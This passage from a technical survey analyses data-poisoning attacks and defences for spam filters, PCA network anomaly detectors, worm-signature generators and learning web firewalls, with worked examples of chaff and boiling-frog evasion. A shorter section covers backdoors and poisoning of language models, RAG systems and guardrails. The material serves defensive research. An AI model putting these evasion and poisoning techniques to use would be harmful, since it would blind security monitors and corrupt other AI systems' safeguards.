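A real quiz set would include some ham close to the boundary, so training on even part of a dictionary would probably make the filter misclassify a few messages. Neither Berkeley evaluation reports a test with split dictionaries, so it is unknown whether those errors would be enough for RONI to reject the attack message. The perfect detection rate therefore applies only to attackers who put the whole dictionary in each message.

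A proposal that needs much less computation is to cap the number of tokens the filter learns from each message. In the earlier example, 101 dictionary messages were sent to an inbox of 10,000. If the filter learns only 5,000 random tokens from each of them, each word in the 90,000-word Usenet list enters the training data about six times instead of 101. A word that had appeared in 20 ham messages then gets a raw score of about 0.22, compared with 0.83 without the cap. The cap doesn't protect words that the filter had never seen before the attack, because even six appearances in spam give them a smoothed score of about 0.92.

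As with a length limit, an attacker can get around the cap by splitting the dictionary over more messages. Each message then does less harm on its own, which makes it harder for RONI to catch. The two defences may therefore work less well together than their separate results suggest.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes a targeted poisoning attack called StingRay. Each poisoned example closely resembles an ordinary one and has a correct label, but together the examples shift the classifier's boundary so that the classifier mislabels the target. StingRay worked against four applications, which used three learning algorithms, and got past three defences against poisoning.

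Testing by removal has a similar weakness. *RAGuard* (2026) describes a defence for language models that look up documents before answering. The defence leaves out one document at a time and checks how much the answer changes. If several poisoned documents support the same false answer, leaving out any one of them makes little difference. *RAGuard* proposes removing the most suspicious document and then testing the rest again, but gives no results for this remedy.

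### Adjusting the filter

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that leaves the poisoned messages in the training set. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate messages (ham), but it tends to raise spam scores too. If all scores rose together, ham would still score lower than spam, and the owner could repair the filter by moving the two thresholds that separate ham, unsure and spam.

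Their "dynamic threshold" method trains SpamBayes on half of the training messages and uses it to score the other half. For each possible threshold t, it calculates

g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

The value g(t) is the share of spam among messages on the wrong side of t. The method puts the ham threshold where g is 0.05 and the spam threshold where g is 0.95. A variant uses 0.10 and 0.90, which leaves a narrower range for unsure messages.

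With these thresholds, the filter no longer labelled any ham as spam and labelled only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up just 1% of the inbox. The scores had evidently not risen equally, because words typical of spam already have high scores and can't rise much further, while rare words from legitimate mail can go from nearly 0 to above 0.8.

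The defence protects legitimate mail, but the user has to sort nearly all the spam by hand. It would therefore thwart a business owner who attacks the filter to block a rival's messages, but a spammer who wants the user to see advertisements would still achieve much of that goal.

Miller and colleagues instead changed the statistical model of a naive Bayes filter, which normally describes all spam with a single set of word frequencies. Poison that resembles ham distorts these frequencies. Their filter can use two sets, one for real spam and one for a possible attack, and a standard fitting procedure divides the messages between them. The filter uses the second set only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh a statistical penalty for complexity. If most messages in one group look more like ham than spam, the filter discards that group.

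This defence doesn't need a clean initial training set. Miller and colleagues tested it on the same TREC corpus as the Berkeley group, with about 16,000 ordinary training messages and up to 100,000 attack messages. When the attack came during retraining, their filter's accuracy stayed around 90%, while ordinary naive Bayes rapidly lost accuracy once there were more than 20,000 attack messages. When the attack messages were in the initial training set, their filter did about as well as ordinary naive Bayes against weak attacks and far better against strong ones.

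An attack with 20,000 messages has a contamination rate of 56%, so this experiment provides little evidence about dictionary attacks at 1%. The attack messages were of ordinary length, with words drawn at random according to their frequency in ham, so they were easy to recognise as a group once the filter looked for ham-like messages labelled as spam. Miller and colleagues did not test an attacker who mixes in enough typical spam words to make the attack messages hard to distinguish from ordinary spam.

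### Attackers who know about the check

A defence that stops every attack its designers thought of may still fail against others. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, looked for a limit on the damage that any attack could do. They considered defenders who remove outliers (training examples that look unusual) and then train a classifier on the rest. The attacker knows the clean data and the defender's method and can add any examples that pass the outlier check.

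Their method measures damage by loss, a number that is high when a model fits an example badly. Let L(θ) be the average loss of a model θ on the clean training data, let ℓ(θ; x, y) be its loss on a single example x with label y, and let ε be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The greatest loss that an attacker can cause is then approximately no more than

min over θ of [ L(θ) + ε × max over allowed (x, y) of ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

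Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. For any given model, the worst poison consists of copies of the single allowed example that the model fits worst. The loss of any model under its own worst poison is therefore an upper limit on the loss the attacker can cause, and the formula gives the lowest such limit.

The algorithm alternates between finding the worst allowed example for the current model and adjusting the model to fit that example better. The examples it finds form an actual attack. If the damage from this attack is close to the limit, the defender knows no attack can do much more. The limit assumes that the model performs about as well on new data as on clean training data, and that removing outliers doesn't discard important clean examples.

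Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an ideal defender who knows the true centre of each class and removes examples too far from it. On two image collections, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. The guaranteed limits were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB film reviews, three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. Text has many features, most of them irrelevant to the classification, so an attacker can hide poisoned examples much more easily.

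In practice, defenders have to estimate the class centres from data that may include the poison. The image collections were still safe with up to five poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. With 30 per 100, the attacker could move the estimated centres and change which examples the check allowed, and the error on one collection of handwritten 1s and 7s rose to 40%.

Koh and colleagues then designed attacks that could pass five different outlier checks:

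| Check | What it removes | How the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Examples far from the centre of their class | It stays just within the allowed distance |
| Slab | Examples far from that centre along the line between the two class centres | It stays within this limit too |
| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | It steers training towards a bad model that fits the poison well |
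| SVD | Examples that don't follow the main patterns in the data | It is concentrated enough to become one of the patterns |
| Nearest neighbours | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | It forms tight clusters |

An attacker can concentrate the poison in a few distinct examples and lose almost none of its effect. Koh and colleagues proved that for two common kinds of linear classifier, an attack can achieve its full effect with two distinct examples, one in each class, repeated as often as necessary. The attacker can vary the copies slightly to evade a defender who deletes exact duplicates.

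Researchers tested three attacks designed to get past such checks on 4,137 training messages from the Enron spam collection. The defender could use any of five checks, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. Whichever check the defender used, adding 3% poison, or about 124 messages, raised the classifier's error from 3% to 24%. One of the attacks was slightly less damaging but needed only 27 seconds to find poison that caused a 17% error. Earlier attacks that ignored the checks had failed against them.

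The 24% error rate doesn't show how much legitimate mail the filter blocked. About 70% of the Enron training messages are ham. If the test messages had the same mix and all the errors were false positives, the filter would have blocked about a third of the ham. If all the errors were false negatives, it would have blocked no ham and let through about four fifths of the spam. The experiment shows that poison can get past outlier checks and ruin a spam classifier's accuracy, but it doesn't measure an availability attack in the Berkeley sense.

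The attacker in this experiment also had unusual advantages, such as knowing the training data, the test messages and the defender's learning method. The attacker could choose the label of each poisoned example, whereas someone who sends spam usually can't get it labelled as ham. The poison consisted of word counts that didn't have to correspond to readable sentences, so a person might have spotted it. When the defender used a different training procedure from the one the attacker expected, the loss check significantly reduced the damage. Koh and colleagues did not test RONI, which needs trusted data that their defender lacked.

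### Screening in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly concerns larger models and different attacks, especially backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a chosen trigger. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most defences applied during training are still largely ineffective against backdoor poisoning that looks statistically normal. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive filtering or rewriting of the training data, and its tests include defenders who know the attack's method and target.

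*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) studies a case closer to a filter that blocks too much, in which poison teaches a language model to refuse certain requests. The researchers trained a model on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and removed the half that the model fitted worst. This eliminated only 48% of the poison, no better than removing examples at random. They suspect that the poison didn't stand out because the model had already learned to refuse requests during safety training. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) got poison into the training data of a guardrail, a model that screens requests to a language model. At 1% contamination, the poison made the guardrail block up to 88% of ordinary requests.

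Newer checks also depend on trusted data. *SAGE* (2026) reviews De-Pois, a method that by default needs a clean set equal to 20% of the training data. De-Pois's accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5%. Doing without trusted data isn't a good alternative. In an image experiment that *SAGE* cites, none of five methods for picking out clean examples was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

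*TraceGuard* (2026) tests a training-data filter against targeted and backdoor attacks. It measures separately how much poison the filter removes and how well the model trained on the remaining data performs. Both measurements matter for a spam filter too, because a check on its training messages can remove most of the poison and still leave enough to do damage, or discard so much ham that the spam filter gets worse.

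*SAGE* proposes using confirmed examples of poison as well as clean ones, since investigations of an attack usually turn up both. A spam filter's owner who has found one dictionary message could use it to look for others. This should help against an attacker who repeats the same attack, but future poison may not look like past poison, as Koh and colleagues warn about learning from known outliers.

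## How can an attacker's traffic corrupt a network detector?

Anyone who can send traffic through a network can influence what its detector learns as normal. The detector trains on measurements of all the network's traffic, and nobody labels that traffic as harmless or harmful. The operator therefore usually can't inspect suspicious traffic before training on it, as the owner of a spam filter can with a suspicious message. Researchers have studied this problem most closely on a detector that uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers.

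### How the PCA detector works

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed the detector in 2004 for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities. It is designed to detect unusual surges in volume, such as those from a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a victim with traffic. A surge big enough to overwhelm one victim can be hard to spot on a backbone link because the link carries so much other traffic.

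A flow is all the traffic that enters the network at one site and leaves it at another. Operators can't easily measure each flow, but their routers report the total volume on each link. The detector uses a table of these totals, with a row for each time slot and a column for each link. Most of these experiments used data from Abilene, an American research network. A week of its data in five-minute slots makes a table of 2,016 rows and 54 columns.

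The volumes on different links tend to rise and fall together, partly because of daily and weekly cycles. PCA finds the combination of links along which the traffic varies most, called the first principal component. Each later component is at right angles to the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. On Abilene, four components capture most of the variation in all 54 columns. The detector treats these few components as the "normal subspace" and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic lies outside it.

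Let x(t) be the list of link volumes in time slot t, c their averages in the training data, V the matrix whose columns are the chosen components, and I the identity matrix. The part of the traffic that the components don't explain, called the residual, is

r(t) = (I − V Vᵀ) (x(t) − c)

and the detector raises an alarm if ‖r(t)‖² > Q. It calculates the threshold Q from the training data, so that normal traffic should exceed it only rarely. Because normal traffic drifts, Nelson assumes that the operator retrains the detector every week.

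PCA measures variation by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Squaring gives large deviations a lot of weight, so a modest amount of very uneven traffic can change the components. PCA also treats variation from an attacker the same as variation from customers.

### An example with two links

Suppose a network has only two links, A and B, whose volumes are independent and normally distributed, and the detector uses one component. The variance is 100 on A and 1 on B. The component therefore points along A, and the residual is the distance of B's volume from its average. If the operator accepts a false alarm in one of every 1,000 time slots, the threshold for the squared residual is 10.8. A surge of 10 units on B produces a squared residual of about 100, which sets off the alarm.

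Now suppose an attacker sends chaff over link B throughout the training week. In each time slot the attacker tosses a coin and sends either 40 units or nothing. This chaff has a variance of 400, so the total variance on B is 401 and the component now points along B:

| | Trained on clean data | Trained on data with chaff |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on A | 100 | 100 |
| Variance on B | 1 | 401 |
| Direction of the component | A | B |
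| Threshold for the squared residual | 10.8 | 1,083 |
| Surge of 10 units on B | Squared residual about 100, alarm | No residual from the surge, no alarm |
| Surge of 50 units on A | No residual from the surge, no alarm | Squared residual about 2,500, alarm |

After training, the attacker stops sending chaff and launches the real attack on B. Attack traffic of any volume lies entirely along the component, so it adds nothing to the residual.

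The last row shows that even the clean detector could not detect surges on A. Nelson found the same weakness on Abilene, where two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles lay so close to the normal subspace that the detector was very likely to miss attacks on them even without poisoning.

In this example the false-positive rate doesn't rise, because the detector recalculates its threshold from the poisoned data. If the operator had retrained the component but kept the old threshold of 10.8, ordinary traffic on A would have set off an alarm in about 74% of time slots.

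### What the attacker needs to know

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tried this attack on the Abilene data in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. Their attacker controls one of the sites where traffic enters the network, for instance through a compromised router, and plans a denial-of-service attack along one flow that starts there. During the training week beforehand, the attacker sends chaff along the same flow. The attacker can add traffic but can't delay or discard anyone else's. Nelson also rules out false volume reports, since they would conflict with neighbouring sites' reports and might expose the compromised router.

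The attacker still has to decide how much chaff to send in each time slot. Nelson compares three schemes:

| What the attacker knows | How much chaff the attacker sends |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the traffic | A fixed amount or nothing, at random |
| The current volume on the compromised link | Nothing when the volume is below average; otherwise the excess over the average, raised to a chosen power |
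| The volume on every link, including future volumes | The amounts that come out of an optimisation over the whole network |

The researchers call the scheme that uses the current volume "Add-More-If-Bigger". It puts the chaff on top of existing peaks, which increases the variance more than random chaff does. If x is the existing traffic and a is the chaff, then

Var(x + a) = Var(x) + Var(a) + 2 Cov(x, a)

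For random chaff the covariance is zero, while for chaff that follows the peaks it is positive.

The attacker also benefits from concentrating the chaff in a few time slots. In the two-link example, the coin-toss chaff averages 20 units per slot and has a variance of 400. If the attacker instead sent 400 units in one randomly chosen slot out of 20, the average would still be 20 units, but the variance would be 7,600. Such large spikes are easier to notice, though, which limits how much an attacker who wants to stay hidden can concentrate the chaff.

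The attacker who knows everything, including the future, is unrealistic. Nelson includes this case to find out how much damage chaff could do at most. The attacker chooses a table of chaff, C, to solve approximately

max over C of ‖(X + C) R‖, with total chaff at most θ

where X is the centred table of link volumes and R marks the links that the target flow uses. This attacker may put chaff anywhere, and one might expect the best place to be a very large flow that already dominates the components. But the solution puts all of it on the target flow. An attacker who controls only the site where that flow begins can therefore already send chaff to the right place, and lacks only the information to time it perfectly.

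### How many attacks the detector missed

The researchers used two consecutive weeks of Abilene traffic from August 2004, one for training and one for testing. In the test week they simulated an attack on each of the network's 144 flows in each of the 2,016 time slots, about 290,000 attacks in all. They chose these weeks because the PCA detector missed the fewest attacks in them, so the detector started from its best performance.

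With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of the attacks in the 2008 experiments. When Add-More-If-Bigger chaff increased traffic on the poisoned links by an average of 4%, this rate doubled, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. Rubinstein and colleagues found that using more components did not protect the detector.

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) reported a fuller set of experiments, with somewhat higher figures. With 10% more traffic, the share of missed attacks rose from 3.67% to 28% under Add-More-If-Bigger, and to 38% when the attacker knew everything. With 30% more traffic, the attacker who knew everything could get about 90% of attacks past the detector, but the researchers thought that so much chaff would probably attract attention.

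These percentages aren't comparable to the 1% contamination rate in the spam experiments because they measure the extra volume on the links, not the share of training examples. Random chaff that makes up only 10% of the volume may alter half the rows in the training table.

A 28% chance of evasion may also overstate or understate an attacker's prospects, because the experiments count each five-minute slot as a separate attack. A real attack that lasts half an hour has to escape detection in six slots in a row. The averages don't show how the misses are distributed across flows. If they are spread evenly, an attack this long will almost never go undetected, but if they are concentrated on certain flows, an attacker on one of those flows may go undetected for as long as necessary.

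### Boiling the frog

The operator can make the attack harder by excluding any time slot that sets off an alarm from the next week's training data. This may remove sudden, heavy chaff before the detector learns from it. To get around this, Rubinstein and colleagues used a "boiling frog" attack, in which the attacker starts with a little chaff and sends more each week for several weeks. The name comes from the folk tale that a frog will stay in a pot of water if the temperature rises slowly enough. Each new detector has learned from the previous week's chaff, so it accepts slightly more.

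In the 2008 paper, increasing the volume by 5% from week to week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evasion after three weeks. Nelson's account adds other growth rates:

| Weekly growth | Share of attacks missed |
|---|---|
| 2% | Over 50% after ten weeks |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks |
| 15% | Over 70% after three weeks |

At the slower growth rates, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff. At 15% growth, it rejected much more at first, but after about a month it had learned from so much chaff that its rejection rate also fell to about 5%.

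With this method, no week's traffic looks very different from the previous week's. That is a clearer advantage than the smaller volume of chaff, which *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* presents as a benefit. Nelson likewise compares the 5% weekly growth rate with the roughly 18% increase an attacker needs for a 50% chance of evasion in a single week. But 5% weekly growth compounds to about 16% after three weeks, so the final volume may not be much lower.

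The boiling frog results also come from simulated traffic. The real Abilene traffic changed so much over the six months of data that the PCA detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without poisoning. Nelson argues that steady traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so an attack that works there should also work under more realistic conditions. That seems likely, but the detector sometimes did so poorly on the real data that poisoning could have done little further damage.

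### Detectors that fail without an attacker

In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) had already found that PCA detectors were hard to use. They studied a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, a European research network, and inspected the suspected anomalies by hand. A small change in the number of components could alter the false-positive rate by a factor of three or more, and the best settings differed between the two networks.

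Ringberg and colleagues also found an accidental equivalent of chaff. A short but drastic event on Geant affected the components so much that it became part of the normal subspace, and the detector largely failed to flag it. They argue that such contamination can also increase false positives, because it distorts what the detector treats as normal. Nelson cites later work that attributed the detector's sensitivity to its failure to account for how traffic in one time slot depends on earlier traffic.

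Even when an alarm is real, the operator may not know what to do about it, because the residual shows that something unusual happened in a given time slot but isn't directly tied to a particular router or flow. Ringberg and colleagues found that the usual method of locating the source attributed a large share of the alarms to a very small set of places.

This fragility could help an attacker who wants the operator to give up on the detector. If the false-positive rate can triple when someone chooses six components instead of five, an operator who sees it triple is more likely to blame the settings than to suspect poisoning.

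### Poisoning that blocks good traffic

The PCA detector learns what normal traffic looks like. An attacker's chaff becomes part of the traffic it learns from, which usually makes the detector more tolerant. Systems that learn what attacks look like can instead become less tolerant, because an attacker can include harmless content in the attacks they learn from.

Autograph, one such system, generated signatures for worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. A signature is a pattern of bytes that a firewall can block. Autograph first picked out suspicious computers, such as those that scanned the network for others to infect, and then looked for patterns that occurred often in their traffic.

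Chung and Mok described an "allergy attack" on Autograph in 2006. The attacker's computer scans the network until Autograph marks the computer as suspicious, then sends traffic that resembles ordinary requests. Autograph turns the common patterns in these requests into signatures, and the firewall blocks legitimate users whose requests contain them. As in the dictionary attack on spam filters, the attacker does something that deserves a bad label and attaches ordinary content to it.

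The owner could compare each new signature with a collection of normal traffic and discard any that match. This resembles the RONI check on spam messages. In a second paper, published in 2007, Chung and Mok argued that such a collection isn't enough because normal traffic changes, so an attacker can choose patterns that the collection doesn't contain but that will appear in legitimate traffic later.

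In 2006, Newsome, Karp and Song described a related attack on Polygraph, which generated signatures for worms that change their form with each copy. One version of Polygraph scored each token, or short string of bytes, by how much more often it occurred in worm samples than in normal traffic. It then added the scores of the tokens in a new request, much as a naive Bayes spam filter does. In the "correlated outlier" attack, the worm's author pads the worm with unnecessary tokens that also occur in some legitimate requests.

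Suppose a token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in worm samples to its frequency in normal traffic. The worm needs one token, which also occurs in 0.01% of normal requests. The attacker adds three more tokens to every sample. In normal traffic, these three always occur together, in 1% of requests, perhaps because they all come from one popular program.

| Request | Calculation | Score |
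|---|---|---|
| Later copy of the worm, without the added tokens | ln(1 / 0.0001) | 9.2 |
| Harmless request with the three added tokens | 3 × ln(1 / 0.01) | 13.8 |

Any threshold low enough to stop the later copy of the worm also blocks the harmless requests. The scoring method counts the same evidence three times because it treats the three tokens as independent, although they always occur together. The owner has to either let the worm through or block 1% of legitimate traffic, in which case the attack works as an availability attack.

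The same trick can also cause false negatives in Polygraph. Rubinstein and colleagues' *ANTIDOTE* describes a "red herring" attack on a version of Polygraph whose signatures require several tokens to occur together. The attacker adds unnecessary tokens to the early copies of the worm, and Polygraph includes them in the signature. The attacker then leaves these tokens out of later copies, which no longer match. Whether added tokens lead to false positives or false negatives thus depends on how the learning algorithm combines them.

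### Is chaff an availability attack?

Nelson classifies the chaff attack on the PCA detector as an integrity attack, because the attacker wants a later denial-of-service attack to go undetected. But in *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein and colleagues say that the poisoning "throws off the balance between false positives and false negatives". If the poisoning ruins the detector as a whole, the case for calling it an availability attack is stronger.

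The researchers tested the detector at every possible threshold. A high threshold misses many attacks, while a low one raises many false alarms. A good detector has some threshold in between at which both error rates are low. With 10% chaff, no threshold gave a reasonable compromise between the two error rates. With 20%, the detector was close to random guessing.

A detector that guesses at random flags the same share of harmless time slots as of slots with an attack. In the formula that Axelsson used for the value of an alarm, the two rates then cancel out, leaving

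P(I | A) = P(I)

If one slot in 1,000 contains an attack, only one alarm in 1,000 is real, whatever the threshold. The alarms are useless.

The operator may not notice, however. Nelson reports that as the chaff increased, the detection rate and the false-positive rate both fell. The poisoned detector therefore raises fewer alarms, and nothing would prompt the operator to switch it off. False positives become a problem only if the operator realises that the detector is missing attacks and lowers the threshold to catch more.

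The curves also average 144 trials, each with chaff on a different flow, and appear to measure how well the detector catches attacks on that flow. They give little indication of whether chaff on one flow makes the detector worse at catching attacks on the other 143.

The chaff attack is therefore best classified as a targeted integrity attack. It can make the detector useless, but it works only while the operator still trusts the detector.

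Rubinstein and colleagues said in their 2008 paper that future work would look for ways to increase the PCA detector's false positives, but their fuller experiments again focused on evasion. In the two-link example, an attacker could increase false positives by making traffic on A look steadier than it is, rather than making traffic on B more variable. Whenever A carries less than 20 units above its average, the attacker tops it up to that level. This takes about 20 units of chaff per time slot, the same as the coin-toss attack on B.

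In the training data, A's variance then falls from 100 to about 0.6. The component points along B, and the threshold for the squared residual drops to about 6. When the attacker stops sending chaff, ordinary traffic on A sets off an alarm in about 97% of time slots until the operator retrains the detector on clean data. The attack would be harder on a real network, because the daily cycle that the attacker hid on one link would still appear on others. Still, the example shows that chaff can make a detector less tolerant instead of more tolerant.

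### A more resistant detector

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, got a more encouraging result with a different kind of detector, the autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. One trained on normal data reconstructs normal data well, so a large reconstruction error sets off an alarm. Like the PCA detector, it flags data that doesn't fit its model of normal data.

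The detector monitored sensors in a small water treatment plant built for research. Kravchik and Shabtai assumed that an attacker controlled a sensor and wanted it to report false values later, such as a low water level in a full tank, to make the tank overflow. The attacker knew everything about the detector and could poison it gradually as it retrained. But the detector learned only from data that had not set off an alarm. To succeed, the attacker needed the final model to accept the attack without raising false alarms on clean data.

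The researchers tried to use poisoning to hide ten attacks taken from a public dataset of the plant's data. Most of the false values were too extreme for poisoning to hide, so the researchers tested weaker versions. They could hide four of the ten, at between about a third and 70% of their original strength. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these. The fourth had needed no poisoning because its error was already below the alarm threshold, and lowering that threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped it.

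Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the laws of physics make such a detector harder to manipulate. The water level in a tank depends on the flow into it, so a false reading from one sensor conflicts with the others. The neural network's small size may also have helped, since the attacker could not change its response to one input without affecting others. Neither explanation necessarily applies to network traffic, where an attacker can send real traffic that every router along the way will measure correctly.

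The study also provides little evidence about availability attacks, even on the same detector, because Kravchik and Shabtai deliberately avoided causing false alarms on valid data. When their poison did cause some, they called the model "over-poisoned" and added clean data until the alarms stopped. In tests on artificial signals, they could not hide stronger attacks without setting off an alarm on either the poison or clean data. An attacker who wanted false alarms would consider an alarm on clean data a success.

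### Web firewalls that learn from live traffic

*WAPP* (September 2026) found much less resistance in a type of web application firewall, a filter that screens the requests users send to a website. Most web application firewalls block known attack patterns. The type in this study learns an allowlist, a description of the values that legitimate users enter in each field, and blocks everything else.

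In a pilot test, a firewall learned the rule for a username field from 800 legitimate values and then blocked all ten attacks. When the researchers added eight malicious values to the training data, a contamination rate of 1%, the firewall let through nine of the ten attacks. With 24 malicious values, it let through all ten. It accepted all 200 legitimate test values throughout, so an operator who watched only for false positives would not have noticed the problem.

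The main experiment used 990 legitimate values, and even lower contamination rates weakened the firewall. At 0.2% contamination, or about two malicious values, the firewall let through an average of 17% of the attacks. At 0.5%, or about five values, it let through half. An allowlist is easy to poison because a few malicious values can add the special characters that attacks need. The experiment assumed that these values had already got past the website's defences, and it used test applications rather than real users' traffic.

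The proposed defence stopped the poisoning but made the firewall block legitimate input. Among other checks, it allows a special character only if at least 90% of the training values contain it. With this defence, the firewall let through none of the test attacks at contamination rates of up to 10%. But it blocked 12 of 15 legitimate values in the username field and all 15 in the free-text comments field. The samples are small, but with error rates of 80% and 100%, these rules were almost certainly unusable. On a separate set of 180 more structured values, the full set of checks blocked only 2.2%.

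The 90% rule might also let an attacker block legitimate users directly. Suppose 95% of the legitimate values in a field contain a hyphen, and the firewall has no ready-made pattern for that field. If an attacker supplies slightly more than 5% of the training values, all without hyphens, the share with hyphens falls below 90%. The firewall then removes the hyphen from the allowlist and rejects 95% of legitimate values. The adaptive attackers in *WAPP* tried to get a forbidden character allowed, which the 90% rule makes difficult. Removing an allowed character would take far fewer values, and each could be harmless.

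## How much poisoned data can a learning algorithm tolerate?

Some ways of summarising data fail when an attacker controls a single value, while others work until the attacker controls half of the values. Take the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, whose mean and median are both 4. If an attacker replaces the 6 with 6,000, the mean rises to about 1,203, but the median is still 4. A larger number would raise the mean further. The attacker has to replace three of the five numbers to move the median without limit.

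The breakdown point is the share of the data that an attacker must control to change a result without limit. For a long list of numbers, it is practically 0% for the mean and 50% for the median.

A high breakdown point limits the damage from poisoned data but doesn't prevent it. If an attacker replaces the 2 and the 3 in the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 with huge numbers, the median moves from 4 to 6. The breakdown point is the share of poisoned data at which an estimate's error can grow without limit, but a filter's error rate can't exceed 100%, and the filter may become unusable at 10%. Its owner therefore needs to know how much error a given amount of poison can cause.

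### A limit for every learning algorithm

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit that applies to almost any classification task. In their model, an attacker chooses both the content and the label of a share β of the training examples, and the rest are honest and correctly labelled. No algorithm can then reliably learn to an error rate below ε if

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

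For an error rate of 1%, the attacker needs 0.99% of the examples, and for 10% the attacker needs 9.1%.

The proof relies on two situations that produce the same training data. Suppose a user has 1,000 honest messages, of which ten are invoices, all legitimate. An attacker adds ten similar invoices labelled as spam, so the training data now contains ten invoices with each label. The data would be the same if invoices were really spam and the attacker had added ten labelled as legitimate. Whatever the algorithm decides about invoices, it is wrong in one of these situations, and the mistake affects 1% of the mail. The attacker supplied ten of the 1,010 messages, or 0.99%.

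This limit applies to the best possible algorithm, and a particular filter may do far worse. The attacker in the proof can force an error rate of about 1% by controlling 1% of the examples. With the same share of poisoned examples, the dictionary attack made SpamBayes misclassify more than a third of legitimate mail. Most of that damage comes from the way SpamBayes learns, and a better algorithm might avoid it.

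A real attacker may also do less damage than the bound allows, because the attacker in the proof can put a false label on an ordinary invoice, which a spammer usually can't do. But a low error rate can include a serious failure, because the bound applies only to the overall rate. If a customer sends 1% of a company's mail, a filter that blocks every one of that customer's messages can have an error rate of only 1%.

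### Replacing variance in the network detector

Chaff can mislead the PCA detector because variance has the same weakness as the mean. In the list above, replacing the 6 with 6,000 raises the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, from about 1.6 to about 2,700.

Rubinstein and colleagues built a more resistant detector, ANTIDOTE, around the median absolute deviation (MAD). To calculate the MAD, you find the median of a list, measure each number's distance from it, and take the median of those distances. For the list above, the MAD is 1 both before and after the attacker inserts 6,000. The MAD's breakdown point is 50%, the highest possible.

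ANTIDOTE learns what normal traffic looks like in four steps:

1. It finds the centre of the training data with the spatial median, the point whose total distance to all the training points is smallest.
2. It looks for the direction in which the traffic has the largest MAD. An exact search would take too long, so a method called PCA-GRID tries a grid of angles between its best direction so far and each link in turn, then searches a narrower range of angles around the best result.
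3. It removes the variation along that direction from the data and repeats the search until it has enough components.
4. It calculates the residuals, the parts of the traffic that these components don't explain, and sets the alarm threshold from their median and MAD.

In symbols, the direction v in step 2 solves

max over v of MAD( vᵀ(x(t) − c) ), with ‖v‖ = 1

where x(t) is the list of link volumes in time slot t and c is the centre.

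The original detector set its threshold on the assumption that residuals follow a normal distribution. The actual residuals included more extreme values than that. Nelson found that the old threshold was far too low for the new components and would have flagged too much normal traffic. ANTIDOTE therefore assumes a Laplace distribution, in which extreme values are more common. If m is the median of the squared residuals and β is now the false-positive rate the operator is aiming for, the threshold is

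Q = m + b × ln( 1 / (2β) ), where b = MAD / ln 2

For a target of 0.1%, the threshold is about nine median absolute deviations above the median. A few very large residuals in the training data barely change it.

### How well ANTIDOTE worked

With clean training data, Rubinstein and colleagues found no significant difference in false negatives or false positives between ANTIDOTE and the PCA detector. With 10% chaff, the PCA detector's tradeoff between the two errors became much worse, while ANTIDOTE's changed only slightly. Attackers who timed their chaff to coincide with traffic peaks got about half as many attacks past ANTIDOTE as past the PCA detector. The PCA detector missed 28% of attacks at that level of chaff, so ANTIDOTE would still have missed about one in seven, nearly four times the PCA detector's rate on clean data.

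The later *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) reports that ANTIDOTE also had a significantly lower false-positive rate under poisoning. This probably means a lower rate at the same detection rate, because chaff reduces the total number of alarms the PCA detector raises.

The experiments probably understate both detectors' false positives. As examples of harmless traffic, the researchers used only time slots in which every flow stayed close to its usual trend. This left out harmless but unusual traffic, which is the most likely to cause a false alarm.

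Nelson found that even without poisoning, ANTIDOTE was much better than the PCA detector at identifying attacks between Chicago and Los Angeles, although one flow in Washington remained moderately exposed under both.

The breakdown point depends on how many time slots the attacker changes, not how much traffic the attacker adds, so it doesn't guarantee that ANTIDOTE will resist chaff. In the earlier example with two links, where the standard deviation was 10 on link A and 1 on link B, an attacker who sends 400 units over B in one slot out of 20 greatly increases B's variance. But B's MAD, scaled to be comparable with a standard deviation, rises only from 1 to about 1.1. The main component stays close to A, and the detector can still recognise a surge on B.

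If the attacker instead tosses a coin in each slot and sends either 40 units or nothing, the chaff shifts half of the slots by a constant amount, and the detector can't distinguish the normal half. The scaled MAD on B rises to about 30, and the component turns towards B just as it does in ordinary PCA. Nelson observed the same problem in the Abilene experiments, where random chaff worked about as well against ANTIDOTE as against the PCA detector.

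The attacker who knew everything about the network did worst against ANTIDOTE. But that attacker had optimised the chaff against PCA, so the result doesn't show how ANTIDOTE would fare against chaff designed to increase the median absolute deviation (MAD).

### How far poison can drag an average

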